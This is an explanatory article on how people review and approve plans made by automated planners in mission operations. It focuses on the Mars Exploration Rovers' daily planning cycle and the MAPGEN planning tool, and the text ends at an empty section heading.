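# Human review and approval of machine-generated plans in mission operations

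## Automated planners, flight rules and approval

An automated planner is software that selects and schedules activities so that the plan meets its goals without breaking any of its stated constraints. Space agencies and armed forces have used such programs since about 1990 to draft schedules for telescopes, rovers, orbiters and aircraft. In most of these uses, the program's output is a proposal that people inspect, change and approve before it is carried out.

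Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an account of NASA software for crewed missions, divides the work of a control centre into four jobs. Monitoring establishes the spacecraft's state, planning decides what it will do and when, execution carries out the activities and checks how each one ended, and fault management deals with whatever has gone wrong. Controllers traditionally planned by hand. Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan (2005), in *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling*, called hand planning by large expert teams expensive, slow and error-prone, but said that few systems for dividing the work between people and programs were yet in real use.

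### A picture, a drive and a relay pass

A planner takes a domain model, a starting state and a list of requests, and returns an activity plan, which is a timed set of activities for the vehicle. The domain model is a formal description of the mission's activities, resources and rules. It is the planner's only source of information about how the vehicle and its surroundings behave. Some of the rules are flight rules, the written rules for operating a spacecraft safely. Others describe how the hardware works or how much energy is available. A hard constraint is a condition that every valid plan must satisfy.

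Take a rover on Mars that wakes at 9:00 local time. Scientists want a picture of a rock, which needs five minutes of camera time somewhere between 10:10 and 10:30. They also want a drive of 60 minutes. At 12:00 an orbiter passes overhead, and for 20 minutes the rover can send it data for relay to Earth (the downlink; the uplink carries commands the other way). The domain model holds four rules:

- The camera needs 25 minutes of heating, and the picture has to start within ten minutes of the end of heating.
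- The camera cannot work while the rover is moving.
- The heater and the wheel motors cannot draw power at the same time.
- The drive has to end by 12:00, because the rover transmits standing still.

The example is invented except for the heating time and the limits on the picture, which come from illustrations in two papers on the planner NASA built for its Mars Exploration Rovers: *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, and *MAPGEN Planner*, by Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues.

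Let the start times of the heating, the picture and the drive be *h*, *p* and *d*. The heating rule becomes *h* + 25 ≤ *p* ≤ *h* + 35, in minutes. The picture's own limits become 10:10 ≤ *p* ≤ 10:25, and the drive must start between 9:00 and 11:00. Time points linked by minimum and maximum separations like these form a simple temporal network, and a computer can quickly test whether any schedule satisfies all the constraints.

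The two rules against overlap are harder to handle because each allows either activity to go first. The planner has to pick an order and check whether the rest still fits. In this case, two orders work.

| Activity | Picture first | Drive first |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the camera | 9:45–10:10 | 10:00–10:25 |
| Take the picture | 10:10–10:15 | 10:25–10:30 |
| Drive | 10:15–11:15 | 9:00–10:00 |
| Relay pass | 12:00–12:20 | 12:00–12:20 |

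If the picture comes first, the table shows only one of many possible schedules. The heating can start anywhere from 9:35 to 10:00, the picture from 10:10 to 10:25 and the drive from 10:15 to 11:00. A plan that keeps such ranges is a flexible plan. Every time in each range belongs to at least one valid schedule, as Bresina and colleagues explain, but the ranges depend on one another. For example, if the picture starts at 10:25, the drive can't start before 10:30. If the drive comes first, the table shows the only possible times.

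If the drive is lengthened to 70 minutes and comes first, it ends at 10:10 at the earliest. Heating then lasts until 10:35, ten minutes after the latest start for the picture, which is 10:25. The waking time, the length of the drive, the order, the heating time and the picture's deadline therefore cannot all hold. Such a set of constraints is called a nogood, and any explanation of why a request did not fit is based on one.

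Missions also face oversubscription, when the requested activities need more time, energy or data capacity than is available. *Activity Planning for the Mars Exploration Rovers* describes this as normal for those rovers. The planner then has to leave out some activities, usually those with the lowest priority. Some requests are preferences, which make one valid plan better than another, such as taking a picture as close to noon as its constraints allow.

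An activity plan is too coarse for a spacecraft to execute, so engineers translate it into a command sequence, the low-level instructions that the vehicle carries out. "Take the picture" might become commands to switch the heater on at 9:45 and off at 10:10, power up the camera, turn the mast, expose and store the image. On the Mars rovers, according to Ai-Chang and colleagues, engineers then had to test these commands and get them approved before transmission, even though the activity plan had already been approved. A correct plan can still produce a wrong command, which someone who reviewed only the plan would not see.

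### Flagging faults and generating plans

With earlier tools, a person had to arrange the activities. Ai-Chang and colleagues describe the usual routine with APGEN, a plan editor from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The user lays out the activities, asks the program to calculate resources and identify broken flight rules, and then repairs the plan by hand. For example, the user might schedule the heating at 9:45, the drive at 10:15 and the picture at 10:40. The program finds three faults: the picture is too late, it overlaps the drive, and the camera has been cooling for half an hour. Moving the picture to 10:20 fixes the first and third faults, but the rover is still driving then. Moving the drive to 10:25 removes the overlap.

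This is passive checking, in which the software finds a fault after a person has made it and the person works out the fix. Armed forces had similar tools. *INSPECT* describes a program that checked handmade air campaign plans and alerted the user to inconsistencies. In its developers' experience, such plans always contained some.

A planner that generates plans arranges the activities as well as checking them against the rules. It tries a placement, works out the consequences and backtracks if a rule is broken. A planner that repairs plans starts from a faulty plan, tries changes and keeps those that help. In a middle approach, a person places the activities while the program continuously enforces the rules. For example, the program prevents the user from dragging an activity past the end of its permitted interval.

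Accounts differ on how much planning APGEN could do. In a NASA technical brief, Maldague, Page and Chase describe a second APGEN mode that creates a plan within resource limits for the user to modify. Bresina and colleagues, who built MAPGEN on top of APGEN, write that APGEN's constraints were useful only for passively identifying problems. The two accounts may refer to different versions or uses of the tool.

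Someone who orders a plan by hand can usually explain the order to a reviewer. A generated plan may put the drive before the picture only because some order was needed and the search tried that one first. The reviewer can't tell from the screen whether there was a reason for the order.

### Sharing the decisions

In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a program both make and change decisions in the same plan. The usual reference is a 1996 book chapter by Mark Burstein and Drew McDermott, "Issues in the development of human-computer mixed-initiative planning". Bresina and colleagues cite it for the original notion, which they take to be collaboration between a user and an automated system on a high-quality plan. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of magazine essays, describes the broader idea that each party "contributes what it is best suited at the most appropriate time."

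The term was in use before the chapter appeared. *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan2* (Tate, 1994) described a planner developed at the University of Edinburgh under a US defence research programme. The user and the program worked from a shared agenda of outstanding items, and either could add or relax constraints on the plan. The design put neither in charge, so an organisation could choose how to divide authority between them. For example, a person could sketch the plan and leave the details to the program, or the program could run alone and occasionally request a decision.

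In the proceedings that Ferguson and colleagues edited, Arthur Kirkpatrick, Bistra Dilkina and William Havens require mixed-initiative planning to include interleaved contributions from user and system that converge on one solution. By this standard, a person who only approves a machine's finished plan is not doing mixed-initiative planning.

### What a reviewer can ask

Reviewers tend to conflate three questions: whether the plan satisfies the model, whether the model matches the world, and whether the plan is good. Software helps much more with some of these questions than with others.

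Both plans in the table satisfy the model. A program can verify this for every rule it is able to calculate, faster and more reliably than a tired engineer. These checks reveal less about what a plan leaves out. When the search that Ai-Chang and colleagues describe appears to be looping, it sometimes drops a low-priority activity to save time, so an activity missing from the plan might still have fitted.

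Suppose next that the rock is visible only from where the rover is parked, but the planner doesn't have this information. The drive-first plan still passes every check, and the rover photographs the wrong ground. The need to photograph before driving is an unmodeled constraint, a real restriction or preference that the domain model leaves out. Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens describe several ways this happens. The modellers forget a feature until they see a "solution" that violates it, the modelling language cannot express it, or it is so specific that writing it down would be impractical. Software can catch some of what the model misses. A more detailed simulation might show that the drive takes 80 minutes in loose sand, and records of earlier drives can correct the model's estimate. But a simulation is also a model with omissions, and this one would need a map of what the camera can see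 from each position to expose the mistake about the rock.

Once a scientist notices that the picture must come before the drive, adding that constraint is easy, and the program will enforce it from then on. The program could not have inferred the requirement from its own model.

Mismatches also arise between plans. Frank reports that on the International Space Station, one team plans the orientation of the solar arrays and another plans the crew's activities, and controllers have to integrate the two plans and resolve discrepancies before execution. Each plan could satisfy its own model and still conflict with the other.

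One sound plan can still be better than another. If the rock is visible from both places, both orders are sound, but the drive-first plan loses the picture if the drive runs one minute over. The picture-first plan can absorb a 45-minute delay in the drive and still make the relay pass. A program can calculate that slack and rank plans by it if told to value slack, but somebody has to decide how much science to give up for more slack. *Mixed-Initiative Planning for Space Exploration Missions* (2007) reports that even when human experts produce only a master plan and a "Plan B", they consider several alternatives, contingencies, the likelihood that particular steps fail, and the slack and flexibility of the schedule. Bresina and colleagues judged it infeasible to encode all such knowledge for the Mars rovers, including which cuts to the science would hurt least and how hard a plan would be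 to turn into commands.

### Inspecting, editing, approving, vetoing

A reviewer may or may not have the power to act on what they find in a plan. Inspecting a plan means reading it and perhaps asking questions about it. Editing changes the plan, which must then be checked again, because moving a rover's drive to satisfy one rule can break another. Approving a plan commits the organisation to the next step. The meeting or sign-off where this happens is called an approval gate, and for the Mars rovers it was a meeting of scientists and engineers. Vetoing stops a plan, and the reviewer doesn't have to propose a replacement.

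Approval and veto differ most when the reviewer does not act, because a plan that needs approval waits, while one subject only to a veto goes ahead. Under a veto, the reviewer therefore has to find any fault before the plan's start time. This becomes important when the planner runs onboard the spacecraft and can change the plan without new approval from the ground.

Tate also separated the authority to plan from the permission to execute, and proposed granting each explicitly for specific parts of a plan. A commander might ask for a plan of the deployment phase of one course of action (a candidate military plan to be compared with others), or order the execution of its mobilisation phase alone. Someone can therefore have full freedom to edit a plan without permission to execute it.

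Kirkpatrick and his co-authors argue that when the stakes are high, a system should support close scrutiny and final human approval before anyone carries out the plan. They add that an operator who has to answer to others for a plan needs help explaining it. This need is easy to neglect, but if the operator cannot explain a plan, the people asked to approve it have little basis for a decision, even if the plan is valid.

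### What the evidence can show

Operational records, which count plans issued, changes made and activities completed, are one of four kinds of evidence on whether this sort of review works. Frank describes how astronauts on the space station used new software 22 times over seven months to manage a water-quality analyser and some laptops without the usual support from the ground. The planning problem was small, with at most six activities in a plan and ten constraints. Crew and software together succeeded 88% of the time with the analyser, the only one of the two systems for which the researchers knew the right answers. This figure does not show how many bad plans the astronauts caught, or how they would have done without the software. Logs of edits have a similar weakness, since a change to a plan may correct an error, reflect a preference or introduce a new fault.

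Operators' estimates fill some of the gaps. *INSPECT* states that air campaign plans always contain errors. This deserves some weight because it comes from people who had seen many such plans, but it is an impression from the developers of an error-finding tool, and the paper gives neither a count of errors per plan nor the number that would have mattered.

Frank describes a controlled experiment in which crews and flight controllers worked through simulated missions with communication delays of up to 300 seconds, once following present-day station operations and once with planning and fault-management software. Workload generally rose with the delay, and the new tools reduced it for both groups. But the tools were introduced together with new displays and new rules for talking to the ground, so the reduction can't be attributed to the planner alone, although a controlled experiment could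 in principle isolate its effect. Workload also doesn't measure how many errors people find. In 2005 Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens complained that research on shared planning lacked clear metrics and standard protocols, and that most evaluations aimed to show that the approach could be advantageous.

Accident reports come closest to showing what reviewers miss. Investigators can reconstruct who saw which document, what the rules required and where a wrong assumption got through. But they seldom examine the faults that reviewers caught, so a report can establish that a particular check failed once but not how often it fails, which would also require the number of times it worked.

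## The daily planning cycle of the Mars Exploration Rovers

NASA's twin Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, landed on opposite sides of Mars in January 2004 for a mission of 90 sols, or Martian days of about 24 hours 39 minutes. A radio signal took between 6 and 44 minutes to reach a rover and return, so staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California could not steer the rovers in real time. They sent each rover a day's commands in its morning. The rover transmitted its data late in its afternoon and then powered down. Staff had the Martian night to read the data, choose the next sol's work, and write and approve the commands.

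Mission staff used the term "tactical planning" for planning the next one to three sols from the newest data. According to *From Prime to Extended Mission* (Mishkin and Laubach, 2006), earlier deep-space missions had usually taken weeks to turn new data into new commands.

*A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009) describes the process as it stood after five years. Each day had four meetings at which people could change the plan or hold it back.

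| Meeting | Who attends | What they examine | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science meeting | Scientists and engineers, about 66 people in early 2004 | Proposals for the next sol, with rough limits on energy, time and data | Which observations and drives to request |
| Activity plan approval | The plan's author, scientists, mission specialists and shift leaders | The timed plan, its resource reports and, by 2009, animations of the rover's movements | Individual activities, usually in minor ways |
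| Sequence approval | Shift leaders and the staff who wrote the commands | Command sequences, before scripts merge them | Single sequences |
| Final approval | Shift leaders and the staff responsible for each part | The merged sequences, after simulation | A last correction, followed by another simulation |

Barrett and colleagues give no attendance list for the last two meetings, so those entries are partly an inference from who prepared the commands.

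### From the downlink to the science meeting

The downlink shift, made up of vehicle engineers and instrument specialists, read the rover's report first. They worked out the rover's condition and briefed the incoming uplink shift face to face. *Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication* (Parke and Mishkin, 2005) charts a typical day in early 2004. That day, the downlink shift worked from 15:00 to 01:00 and the next shift from 18:00 to 03:15, so most people from both could attend the science meeting from 19:00 to 21:00.

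The scientists belonged to five groups of about ten people each, covering geology, mineralogy and geochemistry, the atmosphere, the physical properties of rocks and soil, and long-range planning. They argued for their proposals in front of the engineers, and those at the meeting agreed on a set of activities for the next sol. The downlink staff also heard the discussion, and knowing what the scientists hoped to find helped them when they read the results a day later.

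The mission encouraged the scientists to request more activities than the rover could carry out. Bresina and colleagues explain that the scientists had only rough guidance on resources at this stage, and a list cut to fit a cautious estimate could leave the rover idle. If the estimate allowed two hours of observations and the finished plan had room for three, a two-hour list would waste an hour. *Reuse and Recycle* (Paletz, Kim and colleagues, 2013), a study of the mission's activity files, reports that from the very beginning the scientists tended to suggest twice as many activities as would fit. On some sols, a scientist had to accept that the rover would collect nothing on their subject. After the science meeting, someone still had to cut the list, and other people had to judge whether the cuts were sensible.

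### The Tactical Activity Planner

The person serving as Tactical Activity Planner combined the scientists' requests with engineering needs, such as a test of how a heater warmed a motor, and used MAPGEN to produce a detailed schedule that obeyed the flight rules. The planner then presented the plan at the approval meeting, defended it against criticism from scientists and mission specialists, and signed off on its validity. Bresina and colleagues call this meeting the critical gate for activity plans.

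The Tactical Activity Planners had to defend the plan in person, which affected how they built it. In early tests, users found plans that the software generated all at once too difficult to analyse under time pressure, so the planners preferred to assemble plans in small pieces that they understood. In effect, they reviewed the plan themselves before being questioned on it in the meeting.

The planner hoped to leave the approval meeting with an accepted plan and at most a few minor modifications. Barrett and colleagues report that shortening an activity or sliding it earlier was easy in MAPGEN, because the constraints kept its neighbours in order. The same constraints made it hard to move an activity to a different sol, and people rarely asked for that with the deadline approaching. A reviewer who disliked the overall shape of a plan therefore did better to object at the science meeting than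 at the approval meeting.

Kiri Wagstaff trained for the job on Opportunity nine years later, when it also included integrating the command sequences. Wagstaff's *My first day roving on Mars* (2013) describes a shift that was supposed to be easy. The team had to choose one of two rocks, drive the rover a couple of metres towards it and photograph the rover's tracks. But two long observations on the previous sol had left the battery at 80%, and the planners saw that even this short drive would drain it dangerously low. They added a morning nap so the rover could recharge in the sun. That was not enough, and the plan needed several more revisions before it cleared the required threshold by 0.1 amp-hours.

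Meanwhile the rover planners, who write the drives, had noticed a small rock that Opportunity would have to straddle. The instrument arm hangs down slightly when stowed, and the rock might hit it. The planners put a 3D simulation on the screen and turned it to show everyone all sides. A scientist on the telephone suggested raising the arm. The Tactical Uplink Lead, who headed the planning shift, refused because the arm bobs around on rough ground. The team shortened the drive so that the rover would stop at the rock and photograph it.

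Software could calculate the battery problem from the plan and the predicted sunlight. The team needed recent images, a simulation and people who knew how the arm behaved to find the danger to the arm, and they gave up part of the day's goal to resolve it. This is a trainee's recollection of one shift, so it is not evidence of how often such problems came up. The shift ran about two hours over, even though it was an easy day.

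### From the approved plan to the uplink

Once the activity plan had passed review, the team split up to write the commands. By 2009, scripts produced the top-level sequences from the plan after someone had annotated it by hand. Rover planners still wrote the commands for drives and arm movements largely by hand. They could not see what lay under the dust ahead of the wheels, so they broke each drive into short steps, with a check on progress and safety between them.

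Instrument specialists, often working from their home institutions, could usually take a sequence from an archive of every observation the rovers had executed on Mars. The archive might hold several sequences for the same observation, suited to different lighting, target angles or times of day. Barrett and colleagues say a person still had to choose among them because the choice depended on so many circumstances.

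The team approved the separate sequences before scripts merged them. Bad commands presumably took the least work to fix at this stage, since the writer could correct one sequence without anybody repeating the merge. A simulation then checked the merged sequences for timing errors and broken flight rules, and the team inspected the result at the final meeting. Wagstaff describes people around the room calling "check!" as each confirmed that the plan represented their part correctly. This gives every part at least one reviewer who knows it well, but a conflict between two parts is harder to catch because each part can look right to the person responsible for it.

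Barrett and colleagues describe the work as still intensely manual after five years, with people inspecting every new sequence in detail. They saw a tradeoff in which manual work gave people many opportunities to make mistakes but also many chances to recover from them. They base this view on long experience with the process and give no counts.

### Three shifts on Mars time

In early 2004 the cycle needed three ten-hour shifts, one for the downlink and two for the uplink. Staff kept these shifts in step with the rovers by starting work 39 minutes later each day (Bass, Wales and Shalin, *Choosing Mars-Time*, 2005). Someone who started at noon on Monday started at 12:39 on Tuesday and was back to a noon start after about 37 days. Spirit and Opportunity were on opposite sides of the planet, so their teams kept different Martian hours.

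The argument for Mars time was that a solar-powered rover has a limited life, and every sol without new commands wastes part of it. Managers compared staffing options on a scale of 1,000 points. Full mission return counted for 400, staff morale for 100 and other human factors for another 100. Mars time scored better for commanding the rover every sol and for responding to problems, but worse for sustainability. These weights made managers unlikely to choose a schedule that was easier on staff but left some sols without new commands.

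Information could also be lost at each shift change. Parke and Mishkin cite a study of air traffic control in which a quarter of all operational errors occurred within 15 minutes of a controller taking over a position. The handover between the rovers' two uplink shifts was particularly risky because it came after the activity plan had been approved and close to transmission. The mission scheduled a full hour for it, and members of both shifts met face to face to go through the validated plan.

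Parke and Mishkin recommend that a handover convey problems, hypotheses and intentions as well as what has happened. Knowing the intentions also helps reviewers find errors in a plan. A reviewer who knows that a picture is meant to show the soil before the wheels cross it will notice if the drive comes first, but one who has only the list of activities may not. Parke and Mishkin also argue that the late handover was useful because people new to the plan then examined it. This is plausible, but they do not report how many errors the incoming shift found.

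The toll on the staff is better documented. DeRoshia, Colletti and Mallis (2008), in *The Effects of the Mars Exploration Rovers (MER) Work Schedule Regime*, recruited 30 volunteers from the 250 mission personnel and used wrist-worn motion recorders, daily logs and questionnaires. The average shift lengthened from 8.8 hours on Earth time to 10.4 hours on Mars time, and 26% of Mars-time shifts exceeded 12 hours. Reported sleep fell from 8.2 to 6.9 hours. The researchers analysed 22 people's answers about sleep and fatigue, in which 18 reported more fatigue and 12 reported worse concentration. Specialists had advised the mission to schedule no more than four Mars-time shifts in a row, but the longest run of working days in the study was 31.

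Bass and colleagues mention one team member who walked into a wall after a series of shifts and another who reported falling asleep at a freeway on-ramp. They add that other jobs with long or overnight shifts have the same problems. People this tired probably reviewed plans less well than rested people do, but the figures do not show how many errors they missed.

Researchers disagree somewhat over whether Mars time was worth it. Mirmalek (2008) argues in *Solar discrepancies*, a dissertation based on time spent with the mission, that Mars time was one of the central problems in organising operations, even while it appeared unproblematic and essential to the mission's success. Bass and colleagues saw obvious advantages for these rovers, but thought that staff trained for both uplink and downlink work could have avoided much of the need for Mars time, and that a fast enough planning process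 would have let people stay on Earth time.

NASA used Mars time again for its next rover, Curiosity, which landed in 2012, but set firm limits of three months and four working days in a row. When officials wanted to extend Mars time because the rover was behind schedule, they held a vote and the staff rejected the extension, according to Scientific American's *Step into the Twilight Zone*.

### How the cycle got shorter

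The published figures for the first cycles are similar. Bass and colleagues say the process as planned took 19 hours. Bresina and colleagues say 19.5 hours were available for it, and Parke and Mishkin say early operations took about 18 hours.

For the later cycles, Mishkin and Laubach report a mean of about 11 hours, while Bass and colleagues report an average of 8 hours by the start of the extended mission in spring 2004. The simplest explanation is that the cycle was shortened to 11 hours and later to 8, since Mishkin and Laubach describe 11 hours as the first reduction. The two papers may also define the start or end of the cycle differently, for example by including or leaving out the initial assessment of the data.

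Much of the saving came from science planning. Paletz and colleagues found from the official daily schedules that the time set aside for it fell from 8.5 hours to between 2 and 2.5 hours by about sol 85. That cut of at least six hours would account for most of the drop from 18 hours to 11. Managers set these times, so the schedules show how much time managers allowed rather than how long the scientists would have taken without a limit. Still, managers made the cuts because they saw that the teams needed less time.

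Easier work does not explain the change. The rovers used about a third less power in the second half of the 90 sols than in the first, which made it harder to fit everything into a plan, and the scientists did not turn to simpler kinds of plan. But they reused more of their old requests. A scientist could copy the settings of an earlier observation instead of working them out again, and a request that had already run on Mars presumably needed less scrutiny if conditions had not changed.

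Much of the time saved by shortening the cycle came from the unstructured work between meetings, though some formal meetings also became shorter or were merged. The schedules are therefore only limited evidence that people cut back on review. Five years later, the mission still held meetings to approve the activity plan, the separate sequences and the final product.

### Skeleton plans

At first, planning the activities for a single sol took up to four hours. Barrett and colleagues write that by 2009, planning as many as three sols often took less than 45 minutes. They attribute the improvement to the skeleton plan, a rough outline of the sol that a planner made in an Excel spreadsheet before anyone opened MAPGEN.

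The planner began with a spreadsheet template and copied in predictions of when the rover could communicate, which direction it would face, and how much solar energy it would receive. The long-term science team recommended a type of day, such as a drive or a day of remote observations, and the planner kept the template rows that applied. After checking the formulas for start times, end times and durations, the planner adjusted the length of broad blocks such as "Remote Sensing" until the energy balance for the sol was acceptable. If the spreadsheet predicted that the battery would finish the sol too low, for example, the planner could take 20 minutes off the remote sensing block and see the new balance immediately.

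The planner prepared a skeleton plan the day before, often in less than 15 minutes per sol. At the start of the shift, the scientists saw when the rover could make observations and for how long. If an important observation did not fit, they could ask for a different or longer window. The planner would try the change in the spreadsheet and accept it if there was enough power.

This saved time partly because the spreadsheet left out much of the detail in MAPGEN, which modeled every activity in full. Early in the day, the planner needed only an approximate idea of when the rover would be awake and how much power it would use. The skeleton also brought the scientists' requests closer to what the rover could do. In early 2004, they had worked from rough guidance and left cuts until later. With the skeleton, they filled windows that already matched the energy budget and kept to a recommended data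 limit.

Comparing four hours with 45 minutes slightly favors the new method, because four hours was the upper end for one sol and 45 minutes was a common result for up to three. Adding 15 minutes for each skeleton gives about an hour and a half for three sols, where the old method could have needed as much as 12 hours. The reduction is large by either comparison, although the figures appear to be staff estimates rather than logged averages. The spreadsheet probably did little to shorten the whole cycle early on, because it depended on months of experience, from which the staff learned what features most plans shared and how those features related to the communication times.

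Usually, the skeleton was precise enough to make the later work in MAPGEN what Barrett and colleagues call "a simple plan inspection process". Planners entered the timing constraints, looked at the resource predictions and made small repairs, all in about half an hour. The important decisions about how to structure the sol had moved into the spreadsheet and the discussion around it. Barrett and colleagues mention that people occasionally introduced mistakes while editing the skeleton and science plans, and that planners checked for them by hand when entering the constraints.

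Mishkin, Limonadi and colleagues (2006) report in *Working the Martian night shift* that NASA adopted the rovers' operations design as the baseline for Curiosity. Curiosity's planners also start from skeleton plans. For *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2016) held 13 interviews with Curiosity staff and learned of a drawback to this approach. A team that follows the skeleton benefits from work already done, but if new data prompts a change of direction, the team may have to start from scratch and often gets less done that day. Reviewers who want to depart from a skeleton therefore have to weigh the benefit of a better plan against the time needed to make it.

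### One drive per planning shift

Spirit's team stopped working on Mars time on 29 March 2004 and Opportunity's on 6 April, according to DeRoshia and colleagues. Staff then worked between 07:00 and 21:00. According to Joswig and Shams (2011), most of the scientists returned to their own institutions that summer and took part in the planning from there.

The Martian day did not match the team's working hours, so shifts still drifted later for a while to follow the rover, and then a "transition day" brought the start back to the morning. At some points in this pattern, the rover's report arrived too late in the working day for anyone to plan from it before the next uplink. The mission called the affected days "restricted sols", because the team had to limit what the rover did until people had seen the data. Opportunity's scientists resisted at first by putting off refining their plan until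 after the science meeting, in the hope that new data would come in. This became impossible as the arrival times moved further from working hours, and Bass and colleagues describe a change to more generic plans that covered several sols and depended less on the latest images.

Planning several sols at once limited driving most. After a drive, the team needed new pictures to know exactly where the rover had stopped and what surrounded it. Without them, rover planners could not write the next drive safely, and the people at the approval meeting could not check it against the terrain. The mission therefore allowed one drive and one session of arm work per planning shift, however many sols the plan covered. On the other sols, the rover could still take pictures and make measurements from where it stood.

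Barrett and colleagues describe a typical week in which one rover had a planning shift every weekday and the other had shifts on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Friday's plan covered the weekend. The first rover could drive at most five times a week and the second at most three, compared with roughly seven on Mars time. Approved plans also had to last longer. In early 2004, the team could respond to a failed activity on the next sol, but if something went wrong on the first sol of a weekend plan, the rover normally had to wait until Monday's shift for a new plan.

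## Building a plan step by step with MAPGEN

The Tactical Activity Planners of Spirit and Opportunity built each sol's plan with MAPGEN, the Mixed-initiative Activity Plan GENerator. NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed it over three years for $3.25 million, according to SpaceNews. One of its commands produced a complete plan for the sol with no further help, but the operators rarely used that command.

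### An editor and a constraint engine

The mission required the developers to keep APGEN, JPL's existing plan editor, as MAPGEN's user interface. Bresina and colleagues explain that APGEN stored every activity at one specific time and could not represent constraints between activities. An operator could schedule two measurements nine minutes apart, but could not record that they had to stay within ten minutes of each other.

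MAPGEN's reasoning came from EUROPA (Extendable Uniform Remote Operations Planning Architecture), a planning framework from Ames. EUROPA treated the start and end of each activity as variables and stored the constraints that linked them. If APGEN had a camera heater on from 8:00 to 8:25, EUROPA stored a start *s*, an end *e* and the condition *e* − *s* = 25 minutes, so it could shift the heating to another time and work out what else had to move.

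The two programs kept separate databases, and a synchroniser copied changes from one to the other. Scientists also needed to enter constraints that differed from sol to sol. APGEN's screen had no place for them, so the developers wrote a third tool, the Constraint Editor.

Many requests expanded into smaller parts. A reading with the alpha particle X-ray spectrometer, an instrument on the rover's arm, had four parts, which were an arm movement of 100 seconds, eight minutes to switch the instrument on, eight hours of measurement and a minute to switch it off. If a plan held 50 such requests, a reviewer who spent ten seconds on every part would need more than half an hour. The people at the approval meeting presumably judged whole observations instead, and relied on the operator to know the parts of each one.

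### Negative cycles

EUROPA used a simple temporal network to test whether a plan was possible. Every constraint in the network has the form *tⱼ* − *tᵢ* ≤ *w*, which means that point *j* comes at most *w* minutes after point *i*. A minimum separation has the same form, with a negative *w*. If heating starts at time *h* and a picture must start at least 25 minutes later, at time *p*, then *p* − *h* ≥ 25, or equivalently *h* − *p* ≤ −25.

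Each constraint can be drawn as an arrow from *i* to *j* labeled with the number *w*. A cycle is a chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point. Adding up the inequalities around a cycle cancels all the times, because each time occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The result is 0 ≤ the sum of the *w*'s. If that sum is negative, this inequality is false for any choice of times, so no schedule exists.

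The plan for the rover to drive for 70 minutes before taking its picture has such a cycle. Let *o* be the waking time of 9:00 and *d* the start of the drive.

- The drive cannot start before the rover wakes: *o* − *d* ≤ 0.
- Heating cannot start until the drive has ended: *d* − *h* ≤ −70.
- The picture needs 25 minutes of heating first: *h* − *p* ≤ −25.
- The picture must start by 10:25, which is 85 minutes after waking: *p* − *o* ≤ 85.

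The four lines add up to 0 ≤ −10. They form a nogood, and the plan is ten minutes short.

Conversely, if no cycle has a negative sum, the shortest path along the arrows from a common starting point to each time point has a definite length, and those lengths form a valid schedule. They satisfy every constraint because the shortest path to *j* can't be longer than the shortest path to *i* plus the arrow from *i* to *j*. The standard Bellman-Ford algorithm finds these paths or detects a negative cycle quickly enough for a program to run the test while someone is editing.

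### Constraints from the model, the scientists and the search

Some arrows in a MAPGEN network came from the domain model and applied on every sol. These model constraints linked the parts of an activity, so that a spectrometer switched on only after the arm had moved. They also included flight rules against overlap, such as a ban on moving the arm while the rover is driving.

Daily constraints applied to one sol's observations and recorded what the scientists needed from them. For example, several measurements of atmospheric opacity might have to be at least 30 minutes apart. Operators also added constraints by pinning activities to fixed times. They mostly pinned engineering activities, such as communication sessions, but sometimes pinned science activities while fine-tuning a plan.

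MAPGEN itself added the expedient constraints, which recorded the order its search chose for activities that must not overlap. A simple temporal network cannot express "either order", so MAPGEN entered each choice as an ordinary constraint. It then enforced "drive before arm movement" as strictly as a scientist's requirement, although the opposite order might have worked just as well. MAPGEN's screen did not show these constraints, so an operator might first notice one when an activity would not move past another.

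### Choosing which schedule to show

MAPGEN held a flexible plan, but the editor could draw each activity at only one time, so the program had to choose one schedule to display. If adding a picture had moved six other activities to new, equally valid times, the operator would have had to study the whole plan again.

To prevent this, MAPGEN stayed as close as it could to a reference schedule, normally the plan the operator had just been looking at. Bresina and Morris (2006) describe the procedure in *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies*. The program takes the time points one by one. It keeps a point's reference time if that time is still permitted, and otherwise uses the nearest end of the permitted range. After each choice, it recalculates the ranges of the other points.

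For example, two 15-minute activities might have preferred starts at minutes 20 and 30. A new constraint then requires the first to end before the second begins. The first activity can still start at minute 20, so it stays there and ends at 35. The second can no longer start at 30, so it moves to 35, the nearest permitted time.

If the procedure had handled the second activity first, that activity would have stayed at 30 and the other would have moved to 15, which is also a shift of five minutes. The procedure therefore gives a schedule close to the old one, but there can be others just as close. MAPGEN used the same preference for small changes to choose the order of two activities that could not overlap. In this example, putting the second activity before the first would mean a shift of 25 minutes, so a program designed to disturb the plan as little as possible keeps their original order.

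The reference schedule did not have to obey the constraints. An operator could place activities roughly where they belonged and have MAPGEN turn that sketch into a similar plan that did. MAPGEN updated the reference schedule as the plan changed, so an operator's deliberate change survived later operations unless it broke a constraint.

### Moves and the hopper

A separate window called the hopper held requests that were not in the plan. The operator could move them into the plan, move planned activities back to the hopper, and choose how much to leave to the program.

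| Operation | What the operator chose | What MAPGEN worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan everything | Nothing beyond the requests, priorities and constraints | Which requests to include, their order and their times |
| Plan selected | A group of requests from the hopper | Where the group fitted around the existing plan |
| Place selected | One activity and an approximate time | The closest valid time that its search could find |
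| Constrained move | A new time within an activity's permitted range | How far dependent activities had to shift |
| Super-move | A new time on the far side of an activity that must not overlap | A new order that again obeyed the rules |

Suppose the rover's picture is at 10:10 and its drive at 10:15. If the operator drags the picture to 10:25 in a constrained move, the drive shifts to 10:30. The operator can't drag the picture past the drive, because the expedient constraint that put the picture first is still in force. A super-move suspends the expedient constraints until the operator lets go, so the operator can put the drive first.

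MAPGEN left some requests in the hopper. SpaceNews reported that it rejected lower-priority tasks when clever timing could not resolve a conflict. But it could also reject a task that would have fitted, because the search stopped when it reached a limit on search effort, which depended on the activity's priority. The developers accepted this because an operator with a deadline could not wait for an exhaustive search. An operator who cared about a rejected observation therefore had reason to try it again by hand with "place selected".

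### Why operators avoided "plan everything"

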